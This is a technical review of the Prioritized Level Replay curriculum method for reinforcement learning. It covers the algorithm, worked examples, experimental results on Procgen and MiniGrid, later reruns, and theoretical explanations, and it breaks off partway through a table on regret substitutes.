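# Prioritized Level Replay (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, ICML 2021) and its reception

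## The problem and the algorithm

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) is a method for choosing which level a reinforcement-learning agent should practise on next. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The environment is often a game or simulator that can produce a huge variety of levels, and researchers have mostly chosen among these at random. PLR records how badly the agent predicted its own reward on each level, and returns it more often to the levels where its predictions were worst.

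Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) first described the method in *Prioritized Level Replay* in October 2020, when all three were at University College London and Facebook AI Research. According to evanzd's *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data*, a GitHub collection of public review records, four ICLR 2021 reviewers rated the paper 7, 5, 7 and 6, and the conference rejected it. The average of 6.25 was well above the mean of 5.37 for all submissions, and the conference accepted many papers with the same average. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the revised paper, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), in July 2021. The revision added comparisons with rival methods and results on a harder setting of the main benchmark.

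### Generated levels and the generalization gap

In this literature, a level is one instance of an environment that a generator builds from an identifier, usually a random seed. A given seed always produces the same level, and changing it may alter the layout, the objects' appearance and starting positions, or even the rules. Researchers adopted these environments because an agent can do well at a game that never changes by memorising it. With generated levels, they can apply the usual machine learning test of training on a fixed set and measuring performance on unseen levels. A return is the total reward from one episode, which is one play of a level from start to finish. The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen ones.

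Procgen is a benchmark of 16 video games with generated levels. The standard protocol for its easy setting trains the agent on 200 levels per game and tests it on levels drawn from the game's full range. Agents trained with standard algorithms score significantly higher on the training levels than on the test levels in all 16 games.

Before PLR, the default was uniform sampling, which picks each training level with equal probability regardless of what the agent can currently do. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this wasted training time. For example, a maze might require the agent to find a key under a box, move a ball out of the way and unlock a door. An agent that has not yet learned to pick up keys will get no reward there and learn almost nothing, but a few million steps later the same maze may be useful practice. Other researchers had written curricula by hand, ordering levels from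 easy to hard, but this requires knowing which levels are easy, and the seed number used to generate a level does not indicate its difficulty.

### Where the signal comes from

PLR takes its signal from machinery that many agents already carry. The value function, written $V(s)$, is the agent's own prediction of the reward it will still collect from state $s$. The temporal-difference error, or TD-error, checks that prediction one step later:

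$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less (0.999 in the PLR experiments). Suppose the agent predicts 5 more points, receives 1, and then predicts a further 6. Ignoring the discount, the TD-error is $1 + 6 - 5 = 2$, which is positive because the agent is doing better than it first predicted.

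Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) sums the TD-errors from a given step to the end of the episode, giving later errors less weight, to estimate how much better or worse the agent did than its value function predicted. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm in all the PLR experiments, uses these estimates to update the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. It makes successful actions more likely and limits how much any one batch of experience can change the policy.

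### Two ancestors

The use of TD-errors to choose what an agent trains on predates Prioritized Level Replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to agents that store past transitions (single steps of experience) in a memory and learn from them repeatedly. Ideally, such an agent would replay the transitions it can learn most from. How much it can learn from each transition isn't known, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the transition's last TD-error as a proxy, though they warned that this can be a poor estimate.

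PLR inherits the stand-in, and the sampling formula too. As *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) restates it, prioritized experience replay draws item $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the priority $p_i$ is either the size of the error (plus a small constant) or one divided by the item's rank when the memory is sorted by error. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the sampling favours the top items; at zero every item has the same chance.

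Prioritized experience replay feeds old data back to the learner. Old data are of little use to PPO, whose updates assume that the experience came from the current policy or one very close to it. PLR therefore discards the old episode and keeps only the level's identifier and a score. To replay a level, the agent plays it again from the start with its current policy, so past errors determine which new data it collects. Jiang and colleagues call this a "forward-view" variation on prioritized experience replay.

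The methods also differ in how they treat sampling bias. Prioritized experience replay partly or fully corrects for its uneven sampling by giving less weight to frequently drawn transitions in the update. PLR has no such correction, and training the agent more often on some levels than others is how the method is supposed to help.

The other close relative, *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (TSCL; Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), chooses among tasks. A teacher algorithm tracks the student's learning curve on each task and picks the tasks where the student is improving fastest. It also picks tasks where the student is getting worse, to counter forgetting. TSCL matched or beat carefully handmade curricula on decimal addition and Minecraft navigation, and it produced an agent that solved a Minecraft maze that direct training could not solve.

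TSCL scores a task by the slope of its returns, which takes at least two visits to estimate, and more in practice because returns are noisy. This is easy with a short list of subtasks, but with hundreds or thousands of levels, each visited rarely, the estimate may be out of date before it is accurate. PLR scores a level from a single episode, using errors in predicting the return rather than changes in the return itself.

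### The algorithm, step by step

PLR requires a simulator that has some notion of a level, provides the identifier of any level drawn, and can recreate a level from its identifier. Jiang and colleagues shorten this to a black-box simulator with seeds in their ICML slides. PLR doesn't need difficulty labels or control over how the generator builds levels.

For every level the agent has seen, the algorithm stores a score $S_i$ and a timestamp $C_i$, the total episode count when the agent last played that level.

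An episode begins with a random choice between playing a new level and replaying an old one. New levels are sampled uniformly from those the agent has not yet played. In their experiments with fixed training sets, Jiang and colleagues instead had the agent play every level once before replaying any, so each level had a score before the ranking affected which one was played.

The agent then plays the level with its current policy, and the algorithm scores the episode:

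$$S_i = \frac{|A_0| + |A_1| + \dots + |A_T|}{T}, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

Here $A_t$ is the GAE at step $t$. The 2020 posting prints slightly different indices, evidently by mistake. The parameter $\lambda$, 0.95 in the experiments, controls how quickly the weight on later errors fades. Together with $\gamma$, it halves the weight about every 13 steps. The score averages the absolute values over the $T$ steps of the episode, so a level does not score higher just because it is long.

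In PPO implementations that use GAE, the training target for the value function at each step is the current prediction plus the GAE. The absolute GAE is therefore the distance between prediction and target, or L1 value loss, and the paper uses that name for the score. PPO already computes these quantities, so scoring adds almost no computation. Without absolute values, errors could cancel and leave a score close to zero when the agent's value predictions are too high in one half of a level and too low in the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the potential for learning grows with the size of the error, whatever its sign. Later work has examined this assumption in several ways.

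A new score overwrites the old one, with no averaging over visits, so a single odd episode can move a level up or down the list. PPO collects experience in chunks of fixed length, 256 steps from each of 64 parallel copies of the environment, and an episode may span two chunks, so the implementation stores the partial score and completes it when the episode ends.

To turn scores into probabilities, PLR sorts the levels from the highest score to the lowest and computes

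$$P_S(l_i) = \frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}}, \qquad h(S_i) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(S_i)}$$

This is the formula from prioritized experience replay with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The lower the temperature $\beta$, the more practice is concentrated on the highest-ranked levels. Ranking ignores the distances between scores, so the top-ranked level gets the same weight whether its lead is small or large. Jiang and colleagues also tried proportional prioritization, in which $h$ is the score itself, and found that it performed comparably.

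Scores go out of date. A level that the agent last played 5,000 episodes ago has a score that describes a policy which no longer exists. PLR therefore builds another distribution from staleness, the number of episodes since the last play. With $c$ as the current episode count,

$$P_C(l_i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

and the replay distribution mixes the two:

$$P_{\text{replay}}(l_i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l_i) + \rho\,P_C(l_i)$$

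The staleness coefficient $\rho$ is the share of replays chosen by staleness alone. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 200 levels, each level is replayed this way about once every 2,000 episodes. The replay updates the level's score, so a level the agent has since forgotten how to play can move back up the ranking. In the published ablation, the method showed no gain over uniform sampling when staleness was left out.

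Finally, the episode joins a batch of experience, and PPO updates the policy and the value function as it would under uniform sampling. PPO learns from both new and replayed levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant, Robust PLR, that learns only from replayed levels. Because PLR changes only the order of levels, it combines easily with other improvements to the training algorithm or the network.

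The default settings are rank prioritization with $\beta = 0.1$, and $\rho = 0.1$ on Procgen or 0.3 on MiniGrid, a family of grid-world tasks. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues searched five values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2.0 and three of $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1.0, with four runs per game, and chose the settings with the highest mean test return across the games. The chosen $\beta$ was the lowest they searched, so it is unclear from the search whether an even lower value, which would make the prioritization sharper, would have done better.

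### A worked example

The formulas have a stronger effect than they appear to. In an invented example, four seen levels have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 and staleness values of 10, 2, 40 and 1. The calculation applies the paper's formulas to these numbers, with $\rho = 0.1$ throughout.

| Level | Score | Staleness | $P_C$ | $P_S$, β = 0.1 | Replay probability, β = 0.1 | $P_S$, β = 1 | Replay probability, β = 1 |
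|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.189 | 0.9990 | 0.918 | 0.48 | 0.451 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.220 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 0.755 | 0.00002 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.219 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.110 |

With $\beta = 1$, A gets the most practice and every level still gets a fair share, as the word "prioritized" suggests. With the published $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the rank to the power −10, so B, in second place, has 1/1,024 of A's weight, and C has 1/59,049. A gets 99.9% of the score-based draws.

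Adding more levels barely changes this, because the weights fall so fast with rank. With 200 levels, the top-ranked level still gets 99.9% of the score-based draws, compared with about 17% at $\beta = 1$. The published setting is therefore almost greedy, with roughly nine replays in ten going to the level with the highest current score and the rest determined by staleness. Below first place, the score hardly matters. C has a third of B's score but is about sixteen times as likely to be replayed, purely because the agent has gone longer without playing it.

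The algorithm rescores level A after each play. Once the value function predicts A's returns accurately, A's score drops and another level ranks first. Over thousands of episodes, practice can therefore spread across many levels, even though it is heavily concentrated at any given moment. With 64 copies of the environment running at once, several may well draw the same top-ranked level before the algorithm updates its score.

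Jiang and colleagues also tried fully greedy prioritization, which gives the highest-scoring level a probability of 1, and report that it tends to perform worse. This is a little puzzling, because if the greedy rule replaced only $P_S$ and left the staleness term alone, it would differ from the published setting in only about one draw in a thousand. Perhaps the greedy runs used no staleness term, or the comparison was with a higher $\beta$. The method also improved results on Procgen at $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, though by less. At $\beta = 0.5$ the highest-scoring of 200 levels gets about 61% of the score-based draws, so the method does not seem to depend on near-greedy sampling.

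### When the supply of levels is unlimited

A generator that accepts any seed can produce too many levels to store a score for each, so Jiang and colleagues keep a buffer of fixed size $M$. In this setting, the algorithm chooses randomly between new and seen levels throughout training. The best probability of replaying a seen level was 0.5 in a MiniGrid environment of connected rooms and 0.95 in one with locked doors and hidden keys.

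Once the buffer is full, after the agent plays a new level, the algorithm finds the stored level with the lowest replay probability and replaces it if the new level has a higher score. In the example above, the stored level is D. A new level that scored 0.08 would replace it, but the algorithm would discard one that scored 0.02.

Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a running list of the top $M$ levels by learning potential. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is only roughly true, because the replay probability of levels ranked below first depends almost entirely on staleness. If B and D swapped staleness, so that B was the level the agent had just played, B would become the candidate for replacement despite its score of 0.3. A new level with a score of 0.2 would then be rejected, while C and D, with scores of 0.1 and 0.05, would stay on the list.

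## The original experiments and re-analyses of them

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR mainly on Procgen. In the easy setting, they trained a separate agent on each of the 16 games, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. In the hard setting, they used 500 levels, 200 million steps and five runs. Each run's test score is the agent's average return over 100 episodes on levels outside the training set.

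Because points are worth different amounts in different games, Jiang and colleagues divided each test score by the average score of PPO with uniform sampling on the same game, then averaged the ratios over the 16 games. Uniform sampling therefore scores 100% by definition.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel compared PLR with TSCL, the curriculum method that follows the slope of the agent's returns, and with two methods that work on the images the agent sees. Mixreg trains the agent on blends of observations. UCB-DrAC augments the images during training and automatically searches for the kind of augmentation that helps most. It had the best published test results on Procgen at the time.

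On the easy setting, PLR reached 128% and UCB-DrAC 130%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Mixreg reached 114% and TSCL 103%. PLR and UCB-DrAC combined reached 176%. On the hard setting, PLR reached 135%, UCB-DrAC 127%, and the two combined 183%.

The hard results are in one respect a better test than the easy ones, because PLR's settings were tuned on the easy versions of the same 16 games. That search covered 180 combinations, including the choice of scoring function and prioritization rule. Jiang and colleagues then used the best configuration on the hard versions, where another search would have taken too much compute. PLR's average gain was no smaller there, although it scored slightly below uniform sampling on three games.

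Jiang and colleagues report significant gains on 10 of the 16 easy games, counting any game where PLR gave either a higher final test return or faster learning on the test levels. Applying their test (Welch's t-test at the 5% level) to the published means and standard deviations gives a significant gain in final return on eight games: BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Leaper, Miner, Ninja and Plunder. On the other eight, PLR's final return equalled or slightly exceeded that of uniform sampling.

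PLR significantly reduced the generalization gap on 7 games in the easy setting, UCB-DrAC on 5, and the two combined on 10. In the hard setting, only the two methods that used PLR significantly reduced the average gap.

### Game by game

An average of ratios gives heavy weight to games where the baseline scores badly. The table lists Jiang and colleagues' test returns in the easy setting, with percentage gains over uniform sampling calculated from their rounded figures.

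| Game | Uniform | UCB-DrAC | PLR | Both | Gain, PLR | Gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 195% | 286% |
| Plunder | 5.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 71% | 51% |
| Leaper | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 62% | 107% |
| Chaser | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 33% | 54% |
| Ninja | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 20% | 17% |
| CaveFlyer | 5.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 17% | 26% |
| BossFight | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 16% | 14% |
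| Miner | 8.7 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10% | 15% |
| Climber | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7% | 15% |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 6% | 506% |
| StarPilot | 26.8 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 29.6 | 4% | 10% |
| Heist | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4% | 75% |
| FruitBot | 27.3 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 3% | 1% |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 2% | 5% |
| Jumper | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2% | 4% |
| Maze | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 0% | 31% |

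BigFish alone accounts for about 12 percentage points of PLR's 28% average gain, and Plunder and Leaper together account for another 8. Without BigFish, the average gain would still be a respectable 17%. But the median gain is about 9%, so the gain on a new game will probably be well below 28%.

The mean gain from combining PLR with UCB-DrAC depends even more on outliers. Dodgeball and BigFish contribute about 50 of its 76 points, and the median gain is about 21%. The separate gains of the two methods add up to 58 points, so combining them seems to add about 18 more, but all of that excess comes from Dodgeball. PLR alone barely changes the score in that game, UCB-DrAC alone triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. In the other games, the differences between the combined gain and the sum of the separate gains roughly cancel out.

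The hard setting looks better by this measure, with median gains of about 16% for PLR and about 51% for the combined method. Plunder contributes the most, accounting for 11 of PLR's 35 points and 28 of the combined method's 83.

The figures for the combination's improvement over UCB-DrAC also differ. Jiang and colleagues report 28%, but the combination's average score of 176 is 36% higher than UCB-DrAC's 130. Both percentages appear to be right. The 28% comes from dividing the combination's score by UCB-DrAC's in each of the 16 games and averaging the ratios. The 36% comes from dividing one average by the other, and those averages are of scores relative to uniform sampling, which gives Dodgeball much more weight.

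### Re-analyses and reruns

The problem with averages extends beyond PLR. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined results from several reinforcement-learning benchmarks and found that on Procgen, averages relative to PPO depend heavily on a small fraction of the games. They recommend instead scaling each game's scores between its estimated minimum and maximum, and reporting the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

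Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the probability that one method scores higher than another when a game and one run of each method are picked at random. UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of improving on PLR by this measure, so PLR is level or slightly ahead. The measure ignores the size of each win, so it can favour PLR even though the averages are almost equal. In the table above, PLR scores higher on 10 of the 16 games, and UCB-DrAC offsets those losses mostly through its lead on Dodgeball.

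PLR's standing among the best methods was already in doubt at ICML 2021, where Raileanu and Fergus (2021) presented a method called IDAAC in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Most agents that learn from images use one network for both the policy and the value function. IDAAC uses separate networks, and trains the policy network to ignore clues about how far the episode has progressed. Raileanu and Fergus reported 164% for IDAAC and 128% for PLR on the easy setting.

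They do not seem to have rerun PLR, since all 16 of their average test scores for it and 15 of the 16 standard deviations are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues. Their PPO scores are different. Averaging the game-by-game ratios from their table gives about 134% for PLR and 176% for IDAAC. Neither figure matches their summary, but IDAAC leads in both the summary and this average. Their training scores for PLR are best ignored, because they list 2.6 on StarPilot's training levels and 27.9 on unseen levels, and several of the other training scores look more like results from the hard setting.

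Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reran PLR in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using the code that Jiang and colleagues had released, the published settings and ten new runs per game, and got 130%. If the search over 180 combinations had merely picked a configuration that was lucky in its random seeds, the gain should have shrunk in the new runs, but it didn't. The distribution across games was also similar, with BigFish supplying about 14 of the 30 points and a median gain of about 18%.

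The rerun also covers training levels, where PLR's average advantage over PPO was only 8% and PLR scored lower than PPO in seven games. In this setting, PLR therefore mostly improved performance on unseen levels. In BigFish, for example, PPO scored 11.0 on training levels and 3.4 on test levels, while PLR scored 13.6 and 10.8.

The next table compares the easy-setting averages from the three papers. DAAC is IDAAC without the training to ignore episode progress. PPG (phasic policy gradient) also uses separate policy and value networks, but periodically transfers what the value network has learned into the policy network.

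| Method | Jiang and colleagues | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 128% | 128% (apparently reused) | 130% |
| UCB-DrAC | 130% | 140% | 121% |
| DAAC | – | 162% | 137% |
| IDAAC | – | 164% | 130% |
| PPG | – | 152% | 160% |
| UCB-DrAC + PLR | 176% | – | – |

IDAAC's lead over PLR disappears in the last column. Moon and colleagues could reproduce the published IDAAC results only by choosing some settings separately for each game, while Raileanu and Fergus describe using one set of values throughout. With a single set, IDAAC and PLR score about the same. UCB-DrAC's scores range from 121% to 140%, although all three groups used its recommended settings, so a ten-point difference between methods scored in different papers means little.

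Neither later group tested UCB-DrAC and PLR together, so the 176% figure for the combination lacks the independent support that PLR's own result has. It would have been the highest in Raileanu and Fergus's summary, though they described IDAAC as the new state of the art.

By 2022 PLR was no longer close to the best methods on Procgen. Moon and colleagues' method, which updates the value function less often but on more data, reached 185%, and 202% when it also learned how the game responds to actions. In principle PLR could be combined with either version.

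PLR made no difference on Maze and almost none on Heist. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* that agents tend to memorise the training levels in such games because each solution is so specific to its level. They found that agents trained purely to explore generalise to new levels much better than agents trained on reward. Their method, ExpGen, trains several agents on reward and one to explore. On a new level, it follows the reward-trained agents when they agree on an action and explores when they don't. With 200 training levels, it solved 83% of unseen Maze levels and 74% of unseen Heist levels. A solved level is worth 10 points in both games, so PLR's scores of 5.5 on Maze and 2.9 on Heist correspond to solving roughly 55% and 29% of levels.

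### Ablations

Jiang and colleagues tried choosing levels by score alone and by staleness alone, and both methods did considerably worse than uniform sampling. Score alone could be expected to do badly, since nothing then refreshes out-of-date scores.

The poor result for staleness alone has no obvious explanation, and Jiang and colleagues do not offer one. The rule treats all levels alike, so over a long run each is played about as often as under uniform sampling, only at more even intervals.

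Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel also tried five other scoring functions. Three measure how uncertain the policy was during the episode: the entropy of its action probabilities, the margin between its two most likely actions, and its lack of confidence in the most likely one. As printed, the formulas for entropy and margin would favour the levels where the agent was most certain, presumably because of sign errors. The other two are the average magnitude of the one-step TD-errors and the average GAE without absolute values.

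Several of these scores helped on BigFish, but only L1 value loss also helped on Ninja, where the others made no difference or did harm. This is reasonable evidence for the published choice of score, though somewhat weaker than it looks, because L1 value loss also performed best in a search on these same games.

TSCL was similarly uneven, doing well on Leaper and CoinRun but cutting the StarPilot score from 26.8 to 19.8. To make the comparison fairer, Jiang and colleagues also tried adding a staleness term to TSCL, but TSCL worked best without it. Staleness sampling evidently doesn't improve every way of scoring levels.

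### MiniGrid

Procgen levels have no difficulty labels, so the results on them cannot show whether PLR moves from easy levels to hard ones. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used MiniGrid, where they knew the difficulty class of every level but withheld it from the algorithm. In one task, the agent must cross between one and four rooms to reach a goal. The other is a maze with locked doors, in an easier version with three difficulty classes and a harder version with six. The training sets had about 1,000 levels per class, for a total of 4,000 in the room task, 3,000 in the easier maze and 6,000 in the harder one.

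| Task | Uniform | PLR |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Locked doors, easier version | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Locked doors, harder version | 0.65 | 0.73 |

PLR's scores average 124% of those from uniform sampling, and again most of the gain, about 20 of the 24 points, comes from one task, the easier locked-door maze. With only three or four runs per task, this maze is also the only task where the difference in final score is clearly larger than the noise. On the rooms task, PLR's advantage was that the agent learned faster.

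On the harder maze, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels achieved a higher average test return than one trained by uniform sampling from the full set of about 4 billion. That is roughly the number of 32-bit seeds, so the figure may count seeds rather than distinct mazes. The uniformly trained agent would almost never see the same level twice and would have little opportunity to memorise levels, so PLR's advantage presumably comes from better use of training time.

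Jiang and colleagues also ran PLR on the full set of levels, using the fixed-size buffer. It beat uniform sampling on the rooms task, where buffer size hardly mattered, and on the easier maze when the buffer was large enough. Smaller buffers gave worse results on the maze, and PLR lost its advantage there when the buffer held only 500 levels.

To see which levels PLR was choosing, Jiang and colleagues added up the replay probabilities of the levels in each difficulty class and tracked the totals through training. The probability moved gradually from easier classes to harder ones. On the harder maze, PLR found no useful order for about the first 4,000 updates, and then began to favour harder levels. The plots show one randomly selected run per task, and two additional runs followed the same pattern.

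## Three explanations of why it works

### Levels at the edge of the agent's ability

Jiang and colleagues had expected the gradual shift from easy to hard levels on MiniGrid. Their Value Correction Hypothesis is that, when rewards are sparse, practising most on the levels with the highest L1 value loss produces a curriculum that speeds up learning and improves generalization.

They reason that a mastered level gives the same return every time, and the value function has learned to predict it. A level far beyond the agent's ability always gives a return of zero, and the agent learns to predict that too. On a level that the agent is only beginning to solve, returns vary and tend to rise, so the predictions are often wrong. As the agent masters such levels, some of its new skills carry over to levels that used to be too hard. Those levels start to give varying returns and move up the ranking.

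A short calculation, which is not in the paper, makes this more precise. Suppose a level pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the agent wins a fraction $p$ of the time, and the value function correctly predicts $p$ at every step. With no discounting ($\gamma = \lambda = 1$), the error at every step is $1-p$ after a win and $p$ after a loss. The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

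This is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest for levels it solves half the time. It is exactly twice the level's learnability, $p(1-p)$, the measure used in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). That paper interprets learnability as the chance of a successful episode, $p$, multiplied by the room left for improvement, $1-p$. Learnability is also the variance of a win-or-lose return, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) uses this variance to extend the idea to levels with more than two outcomes. In this ideal case, PLR would favour the most learnable levels without measuring success rates.

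In practice a score comes from a single episode. A level with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.1 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, while a level with $p = 0.5$ always scores 0.5. So a nearly mastered level the agent has just lost outranks one it solves half the time, and near-greedy sampling may pick it first. The harm is limited because PLR soon replays the level, and nine times out of ten the agent wins and the score drops to 0.1.

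Discounting also means that, of two levels with the same success rate, the longer one gets the lower score. With the published $\lambda$ of 0.95, an error at the end of a long episode hardly affects the early steps. If the prediction stays at $p$ throughout, discounting multiplies the score by about 0.2 for a 100-step episode and 0.1 for a 200-step one.

A wrong value function is a more serious problem. The result $2p(1-p)$ requires the agent to know its success rate on each particular level. If it cannot tell the levels apart and predicts the same value $v$ on all of them, the expected score becomes

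$$p(1-v) + (1-p)v = v + (1-2v)p$$

which is a straight line in $p$. With $v = 0.3$, a mastered level scores 0.7, a half-solved level 0.5 and a hopeless one 0.3. With $v = 0.7$ the order is reversed. Half-solved levels never come out on top, and a mastered level keeps its high score for as long as the prediction stays wrong. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are why related scores keep sending agents back to mastered levels, particularly in tasks where the agent sees little of its surroundings.

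### Keeping the agent from memorising levels

*How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats accurate value predictions as a warning sign. Two levels may look the same to the agent at some point but lead to different returns. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by predicting the average. To predict both returns exactly, it has to recognise which level it is in.

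An agent that recognises levels can also learn a separate behaviour for each one. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which coloured tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only adjacent squares. One training level has a shortcut. An agent that recognises this level from its opening view can take the shortcut without learning to follow the tiles, and will then fail on a new level with the same opening view. On this account, levels with low value loss are the ones the agent has begun to memorise. PLR seldom replays them, so it acts as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

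Garcin and colleagues quantify recognition with mutual information, which measures how much the agent's policy reveals about which level it is playing. It is zero if the policy reveals nothing. For 200 equally likely levels its maximum is the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3. They use a bound from earlier work by Bertran and colleagues:

$$\text{generalization gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)}$$

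Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ is the width of the range that contains all possible values, and $I(L;\pi)$ is the mutual information between the levels and the policy. The upper bound on the gap is lower when there are more levels or less mutual information.

The policy chooses actions from the network's internal representation, so its actions can't carry more information about the level than that representation does. To measure that information, Garcin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the last layer that the policy and value function share. They compared PLR with uniform sampling and three other strategies on all 16 Procgen games in the easy setting, with five runs per game. One of the three favoured the levels that were hardest to identify, which minimises mutual information directly. Another mixed PLR with that strategy, and the third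 mixed PLR with uniform sampling.

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, published updated results. In the table, 100 is the average test score under uniform sampling.

| Strategy | Training score | Test score | Generalization gap | Mutual information | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 153 | 100 | 53 | 3.31 | 49% |
| PLR | 170 | 130 | 40 | 2.61 | 35% |
| Minimise mutual information | 113 | 97 | 16 | 2.00 | 19% |
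| PLR mixed with uniform | 171 | 125 | 46 | 2.84 | 39% |
| PLR mixed with minimising mutual information | 171 | 131 | 40 | 2.60 | 34% |

After uniform training, the classifier identified the level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, and it usually needed only a single frame's worth of information. These agents therefore retain a lot of level-specific detail. PLR reduced it only slightly.

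Minimising mutual information directly shrank the gap between training and test scores by about 70%, far more than PLR did. It also cut the training score by a quarter and left the test score slightly below that of uniform sampling. This is consistent with the bound, which limits only the gap, and the gap would be zero even for an agent that learned nothing.

The argument depends on two relationships, and the evidence is stronger for the first. Higher mutual information should go with a larger generalization gap, and the rank correlation between them was 0.53 in the 2023 paper and 0.50 in the 2024 one. Low value loss should go with high mutual information, since otherwise PLR would be avoiding the wrong levels, but that correlation was only −0.28 in 2023 and −0.11 in 2024. Both figures also pool different games, so they partly reflect differences between games that are unrelated to sampling.

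In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout, which is unique to each level, and the classifier's accuracy stayed above 60% under every strategy. If levels are this easy to recognise, changing how often the agent plays them can do little, which may be why PLR didn't help there. In BigFish, where many levels look alike, PLR cut the accuracy from 67% to 17%.

Garcin and colleagues also found a drawback. In Miner, the agent trained with PLR did as well on PLR's mix of levels as the uniformly trained agent did on the full training set, but it did worse on that full set. PLR's mix no longer matched the levels the agent was supposed to master. When the researchers added more training levels, uniform sampling gave better test scores, while PLR's scores stopped improving.

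### A game against a teacher that seeks regret

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang describes the original case for PLR as largely heuristic. He and his colleagues had already made a more formal case in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, which placed PLR within unsupervised environment design (UED), the research area that studies how to generate or select training levels automatically to suit the agent.

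They built on PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). PAIRED trains a teacher network to build levels on which one student agent outscores another, and estimates regret as the difference between the two students' returns.

Regret is the return an optimal agent would get on a level minus what the current agent gets. An impossible level has no regret, because no agent could do better. A minimax regret policy has the lowest possible maximum regret across levels. Dennis and colleagues show that this is a useful target when success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose a success is worth between 75 and 100 points and a failure between −1 and 0. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible never has a regret above 25, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least 75. If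 such a policy exists, every minimax regret policy must also succeed wherever possible.

#### Value loss and regret

L1 value loss differs from regret because it counts errors in both directions, so a level scores highly when the agent does worse than it predicted, even if no agent could have done better. Jiang and colleagues warn that in the long run L1 value loss can favour policies with highly variable returns. Regret usually can't be calculated, because it requires the optimal return on every level, so Jiang and colleagues use two substitutes.

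Positive value loss keeps only the steps where the agent did better than predicted. With $A_t$ standing for the GAE at step $t$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0)$$

The other substitute, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

Positive value loss depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. MaxMC reduces this problem by remembering the agent's best result.

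The table shows how much the scores differ in the win-or-lose example, again assuming no discounting and a value function that correctly predicts $p$. The level is solvable, and the agent has already won at least once if $p$ is above zero.

| Success rate | L1 value loss | Positive value loss | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
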